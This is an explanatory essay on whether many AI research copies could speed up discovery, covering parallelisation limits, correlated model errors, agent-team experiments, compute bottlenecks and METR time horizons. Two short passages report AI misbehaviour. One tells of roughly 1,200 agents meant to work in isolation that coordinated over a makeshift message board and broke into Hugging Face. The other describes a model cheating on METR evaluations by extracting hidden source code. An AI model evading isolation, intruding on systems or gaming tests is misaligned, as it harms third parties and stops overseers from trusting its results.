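Trammell's article, which Epoch AI published in July 2026, goes further and argues that at any given time there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work. The usual models have no such limit. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for example, the pace of discovery is proportional to research effort raised to a power λ of at most 1. Extra researchers then always add something, so enough of them could produce any pace of progress.

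Trammell adds what he calls parallelisation technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and putting the results together. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. If L is the number of researchers and P is the number that current tools can keep usefully busy, then

effective research labour = the smaller of L and P

Trammell thinks that in the past, P usually grew fast enough that the main limit was a shortage of researchers. Historical data therefore show what happens when L is the limit, but we can learn little about P from them. If AI takes over research and L suddenly grows much faster than before, P could become the limit, and estimates of λ/β based on past data could be misleading.

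He describes three possible outcomes once AI does all the research and better AI software adds more AI researchers:

1. P grows at least as fast as L. The limit never matters, and the usual models are right.
2. P grows more slowly than L but faster than the technological frontier. Growth still accelerates without limit, but it takes longer.
3. P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

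Trammell does not estimate how fast P grows, but a made-up example shows how much it could matter. Suppose each 1 per cent improvement in AI software adds 1 per cent to the AI workforce, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. The return to research is then 1.5, which is within the range of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite for three areas of AI research. Suppose also that L and P start out equal:

| Rise in P for each 1% improvement in software | Change in growth rate each time software doubles in quality | Time for the whole infinite series of doublings, if the first takes a year |
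| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% or more | 15% faster | about 8 years |
| 0.8% | 6% faster | about 19 years |
| 0.67% | none | never ends |

If P rises by less than 0.67 per cent, growth slows down.

One reply to Trammell is that a company with enough chips could run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. He answers that a model with 10 trillion parameters has at least 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Storing them all with today's technology would take a cube with sides more than 10^(1 trillion) kilometres long. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and many experiments depend on earlier results. A training run is also a long series of steps, and extra chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily make each one shorter.

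Some commentators think that copies able to exchange internal signals and learn continually would largely solve the coordination problem. Experiments would still take time. Others note that the argument applies to research but not to an economy in which robots build more robots, because a second robot factory doubles output.

Trammell thinks that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he argues that the usual evidence for expecting one, and especially for forecasting when it would happen, is incomplete. This seems right, but the argument's importance depends on how many AI researchers today's tools could coordinate. A limit of 10 million might not matter for years, while a limit of 10,000 would already apply to a company such as OpenAI, which may be able to run around 7 million AI workers.

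### Shared mistakes

If one person misses an error, a colleague with different training may notice it. A second copy of an AI model is less likely to notice an error that the first copy missed. Suppose five reviewers each miss a fifth of all errors. If they miss errors independently, only about one error in 3,000 gets past all five, but if they all miss the same errors, one in five does.

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if each had picked a wrong answer at random. In another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rates were 42 and 13 per cent.

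Models agreed more when they came from the same company or were similar in size. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using several of the best models instead of one therefore adds less variety than it might seem.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People taking the same tests would also be drawn to the same wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with people.

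Their results also suggest a problem with letting models check one another. A model used as a grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

### Similar ideas

Research also depends on having different ideas. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with identical answers scoring 1. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

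Some answers from different models were almost word for word the same. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, both began a description of an iPhone case with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Most of the metaphors for time compared it to a river, and a smaller group to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarity scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a style, so they score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs score above 0.8. But pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent of the metaphors mentioned a river.

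People might not do much better, because they have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues started to collect human answers for comparison, but gave up on using them because they suspected AI had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

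### Ways to get more variety

Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing each word that is meant to make a model's answers more varied, but 61 per cent of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8 for similarity. They concluded that developers should also try to preserve variety during training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p probably doesn't increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

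They tested rewording the request instead, using five different wordings for each of twelve topics. One wording asked the model to be a poet known for startling images, and another told it to work out what most models would write and then do something different. The best of these reduced the share of answers that used the most common idea from 48 per cent to about 34 per cent, counting only answers whose idea could be identified.

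Schaeffer and colleagues measured variety as the number of equally common ideas that would produce it. This number rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could easily be chance. Better prompts may therefore spread a model's answers more evenly over the ideas it already has without giving it many new ones. The researchers also did not test whether the more unusual metaphors were any good.

Trammell agrees that copies currently think too much alike, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. But he expects developers eventually to build AI teams that are more varied than human ones, because a model is much easier to change than a brain. For instance, a company could train each copy on a different part of a field. That seems plausible, though the copies would then share only part of their training.

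### Teams on tasks with checkable answers

The simplest way to use more copies is to have each one try the same problem and keep the best answer. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at a problem independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40 per cent with ten attempts and 92 per cent with fifty. But if the model lacks an idea that the problem requires, every copy fails for the same reason. Extra attempts also help only if somebody can tell which answer is right, which is easy for a program with good tests and hard for a theory of consciousness.

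*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compares one agent with four agents working separately, using four tasks that a computer can score. The four agents did better on three tasks. On one of these, a programming-contest problem, their average best score was 21 per cent higher. They did no better than the single agent on the fourth task, improving how a small language model is trained.

The separate agents' progress also slowed. Their best score on the contest problem rose by only 1.2 per cent in the second half of the experiment. Letting agents communicate helped on one task, slightly hurt on another, and did not stop progress from levelling off. On the task where separate agents kept improving, a team whose members periodically discarded their working history still finished 15 per cent ahead of them. This may be because an agent with a long record of its own attempts keeps returning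 to the same ideas.

Larger teams of AI agents have made more progress on software. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to reproduce existing programs, and automatic tests checked the results. On the document converter pandoc, one agent passed 33.9 per cent of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9 per cent, and 1,024 agents passed 55.1 per cent. The first seven doublings of the team added an average of about 2.4 percentage points each, and the last three added about 1.4 each.

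The larger teams also reached the same result sooner. Eight agents took 90 minutes to pass 30 per cent of the tests, 32 agents took 60 minutes, and 128 agents took 30. Sixteen times as many agents worked about three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. This figure is rough because the times come from periodic checks of each team's progress. Reproducing a program may also be easier to divide up than research, because the finished product already exists.

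*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the performance of teams of AI research agents. Performance P, on a scale from 0 to 100, depends on the number of agents N and the time t they work:

P = 100 · g ÷ (g + 1), where g = a · log(ct + 1) · log(bN + 1)

Here a, b and c are constants fitted to the test results. Because the formula uses the logarithm of N, each tenfold increase in the size of a large team adds about the same amount to g. With b = 1, going from 1,000 agents to a million only doubles g. The formula closely matches the test results, but its designers chose it partly because it has diminishing returns, so the formula is weak evidence about teams far larger than those they tested.

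Giving agents different jobs may reduce duplication. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents formed three teams to improve the training of a small language model. One worked on the model's architecture, another on the training schedule, and the third on the method for adjusting the weights. The teams found seven improvements of several kinds. In another experiment on the same sort of task, four separate agents did no better than one. The experiments differ in other ways too, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results comes from dividing the work.

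Adding equipment along with agents also helps. *ENPIRE* (2026) gave each AI agent its own robot to experiment with and let the agents copy one another's code. Teams with more agents and robots took much less time to find a reliable way to do a task. A company that adds agents without adding robots should expect a smaller gain.

### Teams on tasks nobody can easily check

When no test can pick out the right answer, a team can take the answer that most copies give. But if most copies share a mistake, more votes only make the wrong answer look more certain.

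*AI-Supervisor* (2026) describes a system in which agents look for gaps in existing research and keep those they agree on. On ten tasks, the best gap scored about the same with one agent (4.1) as with seven (4.0). The average score was highest with three agents, at 3.39, and fell to 3.19 with seven. Seven agents kept 3.9 gaps per task, compared with 6.2 for one agent, because more agents had to agree on each gap.

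Discussion did help a little. When the system combined all the agents' suggestions without discussion, 23 per cent were good, a slightly lower share than the best single agent achieved. After two rounds of discussion, 30 per cent were good. Ten tasks are too few to settle much, but in this test extra agents were better at removing weak ideas than at finding stronger ones. Requiring agreement might also remove a good idea that only one agent had noticed.

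### Could copies work together better than people?

People in large organisations misunderstand one another, compete for promotion and spend months learning how their employer does things. Copies could avoid much of this. Trammell points out that a new copy can start with the same weights and context as its colleagues and can read their code and experiment records immediately. He therefore thinks that switching from human to AI researchers could cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. AI researchers would also presumably not leave to start rival companies, and in some growth models the absence of such departures would speed up progress a great deal.

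*What fully automated firms will look like* applies the economist Ronald Coase's argument that firms exist because organising work internally is often cheaper than buying it from others. If copies make internal coordination much cheaper, firms should grow much larger. Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote the essay, adds that a very large firm could lose touch with what customers want, so it would still need the test of profit and loss.

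Some evidence suggests that large numbers of copies can organise themselves. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But coordination can fail with far fewer copies. When up to 64 copies rewrote the program Bun, some undid each other's changes until their supervisor restricted what they could do.

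The similarity that makes copies easy to coordinate can also make them less useful as a group. Copies that have the same weights and have read the same records will understand one another easily, but they are also more likely to propose the same next experiment. A manager can give them different tasks, although the manager may be a copy with the same blind spots. Copies at rival companies would still duplicate each other's work, because their owners don't want to share it.

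Better coordination has a growth effect only if its benefit increases with workforce size. Suppose human teams of every size lose half their effort to misunderstandings and copies lose none. Switching to copies then doubles effective labour once, a level effect that leaves λ unchanged. But if the share of effort lost rises more slowly with team size for copies than for people, λ is higher for copies. A rise in λ from 0.5 to 0.7, with β unchanged, would raise the long-run growth rate by 40 per cent for the same growth in the research workforce.

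## What else does research need that copying cannot supply?

Even if copies divided up their work perfectly, they would still need to test their ideas. An AI researcher with a new training method needs chips to try it on, and a chemist needs a laboratory. Economists call such inputs complements to labour if extra labour adds little without more of them. Copying a model supplies only labour, so the benefit of a bigger AI workforce depends partly on how well labour can make up for a shortage of other inputs.

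### Labour and experiments

Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let L be research labour and E be experiments, both measured as multiples of today's amount. Research effort R is then

R = (w · L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) · E^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight w is labour's share of research spending at the start. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. Labour and experiments are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = L^w · E^(1−w).

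Suppose labour rises a hundredfold, experiments stay fixed and the two have equal weight. If substitution is easy, with σ = 2, research effort rises to (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1)², or about 30 times its old level. If substitution is poor, with σ = 0.5, it rises to 1 ÷ (0.5/100 + 0.5), or just under twice its old level.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
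| 2 | 30 times | no limit |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.9 | 7.5 times | 512 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

Any value of σ below 1 limits what extra labour can achieve. At 0.9 the limit is so high that it might not matter for years, but at 0.5 a company would almost reach it with the first hundredfold increase in labour. The effect on the pace of discovery is these multiples raised to the power λ.

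*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses σ = 1 and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of US research spending. With these values, a hundredfold increase in cognitive labour raises research effort 25-fold.

### Chips for experiments

In AI research, the most obvious complement is compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, one of whom said there was already a backlog of experiments.

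AI workers could ease the compute shortage quickly by wasting less, for instance by catching bugs before an experiment starts or stopping hopeless experiments early. They could also earn money to buy more chips, but the world's stock grows only about 3.3-fold a year. Better chip designs would take even longer to help, since factories have to produce the new chips. AI workers also use chips that could have run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

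Research could be fast even with a shortage of chips. Suppose AI labour grows 25-fold a year, compute for experiments grows 3.3-fold a year, σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal. Research effort then grows 5.8-fold in the first year, 3.7-fold in the second and about 3.3-fold in each later year, when compute limits its growth. As a continuous rate, 3.3-fold a year is about 30 times the growth rate of the human research workforce.

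The problem is worse if experiments must be nearly as large as the best models' training runs to be useful. The compute used in those runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continued while research compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the number of experiments of that size that researchers could run would fall by roughly a sixth to a third each year.

### Data, trials and equipment

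Some research needs data from the physical world. One person Forethought interviewed cited robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors as examples, and thought that the best use of abundant AI labour might be to develop laboratories that give results much faster, which might look quite different from laboratories with human staff. AI workers could perhaps design such a laboratory in days, but building it and making the equipment would probably still take years.

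Data for training AI models may be easier to expand. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which argues that most improvements in training methods get more out of the same data. They also cite a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge, which argues that most of the apparent progress in methods comes from better data. Even if Millidge is right, AI workers could help improve the data. Better filtering of existing text seems to give only a one-time boost, but AI systems could keep designing new exercises for models to practise on.

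Some stages of drug development are harder to speed up. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones describes the process for a cancer drug. Researchers identify a mutation that drives the cancer, work out what the relevant protein does, find a compound that disrupts it, and then test the compound in cells, animals and people. AI workers could do much of the early work on computers, choose better compounds to test and plan more trials at once. But a trial that has to show whether patients live for another five years takes five years, however many copies analyse the results.

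Research also needs microscopes, centrifuges, particle accelerators and buildings. A laboratory with enough money can buy another centrifuge fairly quickly, but a new particle accelerator takes many years. AI labour can help pay for equipment and use it better, but it can't replace it.

### Judgement and permission

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI systems may be able to take over some of these decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of its own models with human researchers on decisions in AI research. Models from 2025 did better than the humans 50 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. If this trend continues and applies in other fields, a shortage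 of good judgement could end about as quickly as models improve.

Research also needs permission, and more labour doesn't give anyone the right to build a data centre or test a drug on patients. AI workers can prepare a stronger application in less time, but a regulator still has to approve it, and may have many more applications to read. If developers can't get permission to build data centres, researchers can also run short of chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

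### Opposite estimates from the same companies

The effect of a chip shortage on AI research depends on σ. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using yearly figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. A company that can easily use compute in place of researchers should therefore have bought a lot more compute per employee.

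If each company chooses the cheapest way to get its research done, the formula for R implies

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(p) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, and p is the wage divided by the price of compute. The estimate of σ was 2.58, so when staff became 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, the companies used about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee. With equal weights, a σ of 2.58 means 100 times the labour would produce about 35 times the research effort with no extra compute.

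Whitfill and Wu then measured experiments by the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they calculated by dividing its research compute by the compute in its training runs. Because training runs grew so much, each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to staff, but the companies still spent a rising share of their money on compute, as one would expect if researchers can't do without such experiments. The estimate of σ was now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

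It is not obvious which estimate to believe. The first is based on better data. But if the amount of compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, and it changed σ enormously.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the companies' research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments that year implies a ratio of nine to one, 27 times as high, although the two sources may define research differently. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the error would not matter, because it would change only the constant. But if the true ratio changed over time, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be wrong. The second could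 be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio in effect holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

Even the first estimate is not very stable. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe all their checks as giving similar results, but the change in compute price moves the estimate from above 1 to below it. At 0.89, 100 times the labour would produce only about seven times the research effort, instead of 35.

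Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies run an experiment in which research teams get random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour to keep the cost down. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with double the researchers, the compute, or both. For now, some models leave the question out. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers only how well AI labour can replace human labour.

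### What five AI researchers expected

In interviews held in March 2024 and published by Forethought, interviewers asked each researcher to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee of an AI company, and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person. The company would then have 900 times as much labour. It would have enough extra chips to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training would grow only as fast as before.

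Most of the researchers thought that the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit. They estimated how long various amounts of AI progress would take:

| Researcher | Progress at the normal pace | Time needed with the copies | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
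| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

Even the highest estimate, 20, is small compared with 900. The researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. Researcher 4 expected progress to slow after a fast start, perhaps because the copies would soon use up the improvements that need little compute. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow.

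The researchers disagreed even more about what small experiments can teach. Researcher 1 thought that using smaller experiments wherever possible would speed up experimental work by 5 per cent, while researcher 3 thought it would make the work ten times faster. Small experiments need little compute, and the main limit on them is the time it takes to write the code, so AI workers could run many of them. But some methods work only on large models. One researcher gave the example of training a model on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2.

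The interviewers found the five researchers through their own contacts, and consider them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. The researchers stressed how uncertain they were. The interviews are better evidence that people inside AI companies take the compute limit seriously than of how large that limit is.

### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland start from the opposite question, which is how much slower AI research would be with less labour. They imagine three companies that use the same total amount of compute, about 10 million H100 chips for a year, but have very different amounts of labour:

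| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | today's median | today's mix | world-class |
| H100s per worker during that time | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose 200,000 AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year.

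Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves in a week. He argues that AutomatedCorp should likewise progress at least about ten times faster than NormalCorp, because the step between them is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. His best guess is 20 times faster.

This guess already allows for limited compute. Greenblatt and Lifland use a λ of 0.3 for the expansion to 200,000 workers, so 50 times the speed and 50 times the staff would make research about 160 times faster if labour were the only input.

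They also think that if automation did speed up research more than 20-fold, the first year afterward would probably bring at least three years' worth of overall AI progress. They don't expect 20 years' worth, and it might not bring much more than three, because further improvements could quickly become harder to find.

### Would gains be as large as losses?

The argument depends on extra labour helping about as much as lost labour hurts. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss the objection that it might not, using the example of a wheat field. Cutting the field's water to a hundredth would greatly reduce the harvest, but a hundred times the water would hardly increase it. AI companies have presumably balanced their spending so that an extra dollar is about as useful spent on staff as on chips. Extra labour may therefore add little to their research, as extra water adds little to a field that already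 has the right amount.

The formula for R shows how much this could matter. After allowing for duplicated work, SlowCorp has about 150 times less labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has about 160 times more. If labour and experiments have equal weights:

| σ | SlowCorp is slower by a factor of | AutomatedCorp is faster by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.4 | 47 |
| 1 | 12 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 2 |

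The gain and the loss are about equal only if σ is close to 1. Someone who thinks σ is 0.5 can agree that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still expect AutomatedCorp to be only twice as fast as NormalCorp. The answer to the thought experiment depends on a guess about σ, so the experiment is not independent evidence that compute won't hold research back.

Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that the wheat field is a good comparison. The compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from the early 2010s, so research has been done with very different mixes of labour and compute. AI companies also can't hire people who think 50 times faster, so nothing suggests that their researchers already think at the ideal speed.

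Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. For these aliens, an automated company would be a step much like the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. They could also worry about too much water, but they would be wrong if we are right about how badly SlowCorp would do. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that we should expect a similar gain unless we have a specific reason to think that human speed is close to the useful limit.

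Critics reply that the ten-million-fold growth in compute is the wrong measure. Training runs grew as well, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run may have hardly changed. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates come from this same disagreement. One answer is that AutomatedCorp could build smaller models. If it chose training runs a thousand times smaller than its compute allowed, it would give up about four years' worth of progress in methods, but it could run far more experiments close to that size. This seems reasonable if small models are good enough to learn from, but they might not be. It's hard to see how anyone could have developed reasoning models through experiments on GPT-2.

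Another objection is that AI companies have adapted their methods to today's mix of labour and compute. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each researcher, and a normal training run would not finish in a week. If AI research had always had so few people and so many chips, companies would have learned to train models in a day and to automate most decisions about which experiments to run. SlowCorp would then be less slow, and the matching estimate for AutomatedCorp would be lower.

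Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore both the problems with fitting training runs into a week and any benefit AutomatedCorp would get from having 50 years to run them. They also suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to make up for the time people lose starting a project. This deals with part of the objection, but it doesn't help us imagine how good SlowCorp's methods would be if researchers had spent decades adapting them. AutomatedCorp would at least have 50 years of working time to adapt its own.

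### Weak links

The same formula can describe a whole economy, with a long list of tasks in place of labour and experiments. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that σ between tasks is well below 1, which makes each task a "weak link". In a simple version of their model, total output Y depends on the output Y_i of each task:

Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If every task except one had infinite output, Y would equal the output of the remaining task. An economy with superb AI programmers could still grow slowly if it had to wait for people to do everything else.

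Jones and Tonetti find that automation has raised productivity mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster. If US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have missed 87 per cent of the productivity growth between then and 2023. Better machines for a fixed set of tasks add little, because the other tasks limit output.

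They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the whole business sector's historical pattern, economic growth speeds up, but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, but only around 2060, after decades in which machines take over the last weak links.

The paper is preliminary, and it relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks businesses automated in each period. Its faster scenario also extrapolates from one industry's past. AI workers that could learn most jobs within a few years would automate tasks faster than the computer industry ever has. The simulations therefore show how slow the change could be if automation stays gradual, but not whether it will stay gradual.

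Benjamin Jones applies the same idea to research to calculate how much AI could speed it up. In his main example, σ is 0.5 and machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending. If these machines became infinitely productive at their present tasks, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If AI did only half of those tasks and the rest needed equipment such as telescopes, infinitely productive AI would make research go 1.44 times as fast.

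Research speeds up much more if machines also take over tasks from people. If infinitely productive machines took over a quarter of researchers' present tasks, research would go four times faster. If they took over 90 per cent, it would go 225 times faster, partly because the laboratory could use the money it saved to spend 15 times as much on each remaining task. But more spending doesn't shorten every task in proportion, and a five-year trial with 15 times the budget would still take more than four months.

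The best evidence for a σ of about 0.5 comes from a 2019 study of research teams by Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which found this value for the median field. The study varied the people on a team, not the machines, so its estimate may not apply to AI. Benjamin Jones also points out that a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly as dramatically.

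### Work that growth can do without

In a weak-link model, every task that people still do matters to total output. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work (called accessory work in an earlier draft), which is not. Restrepo assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work given enough compute. As compute grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, but it may leave some supplementary work to people for good.

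Fortune (2026) reports Restrepo's suggestion that the economy could keep growing without much of the work people do today, so companies may never bother to automate it. The compute would go to more important work, such as reducing threats to humanity's survival. On this view, if many people still worked, that would not show that something was holding growth back. A drug company could keep human speakers at its conferences indefinitely without delaying any drugs, but keeping a human committee that has to approve every trial would delay them.

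Growth may therefore depend more on which tasks people still do than on how many. Jones and Tonetti's model implies a slow transition as long as people do any essential task, whereas Restrepo's allows fast growth while people still do a lot of accessory work. But Restrepo describes where the economy ends up when compute is abundant, and getting there could take a long time. He also assumes that compute can do all the bottleneck work. That seems plausible for choosing hypotheses or writing code, but much less plausible for a long medical trial or a decision that the law reserves for people.

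## What has happened where AI labour was added to real work?

The estimate that OpenAI could run about 7 million AI workers covers only tasks that its models can already do, and few jobs consist entirely of such tasks. By late 2026, companies were using AI labour heavily enough for researchers to measure what it adds. Software developers who use it write far more code, but the number of finished products rises much less, and people still set most of the goals. AI companies report that their own research has sped up, but outsiders can check only part of the evidence.

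### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's time horizon is the usual measure of how much work an AI agent can do on its own. It is the length of task that the agent completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a two-hour horizon might take ten minutes to finish a two-hour task.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do most of its hundred or more tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the agent's horizon, the curve has roughly this form:

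chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

The number k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals the horizon h, the chance is 50 per cent whatever k is. An agent with a long horizon can still fail often on much shorter tasks. If k is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, for example, the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on three-hour tasks, but reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about seven minutes.

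*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In his 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

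The 12-hour figure is near the limit of what METR can measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails about half the time. If an agent passes nearly everything, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest tasks and on how the curve continues beyond them.

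Cheating makes the measurement even harder. When METR (2026) began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

### Why a day's task is not a day's job

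An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do anything a professional does in a day. METR compares agents with people new to the project, such as freelance contractors, and an experienced employee would often need much less time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and an automatic test of success, which most jobs lack. METR found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running a test.

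Agents are also uneven within a single field. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies would help only on the tasks with mixed results. A job with even a few tasks of the kind GPT-5 always fails would still need a person.

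METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, partly because they take fewer actions and look up fewer things. This is faster than the estimate from GPT-5's token counts, perhaps because many of those tokens were input.

In November 2026, METR extended its tests to longer and more open-ended work, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

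A plausible reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Training a model to choose a research direction is much harder, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

Another November test, built by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers more professions, with long tasks in 11 fields including chip design, biology, finance and law. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12 per cent. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* ("The best AI agent could not pass 12 per cent in a new test") adds that this model was Claude Opus 5.5 and that every model scored zero in law.

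These low scores probably understate how useful the models are. Safety filters blocked some of Opus 5.5's and GPT-6 Astra's work. The tasks also came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, so the start-ups have an interest in finding work that models can't yet do.

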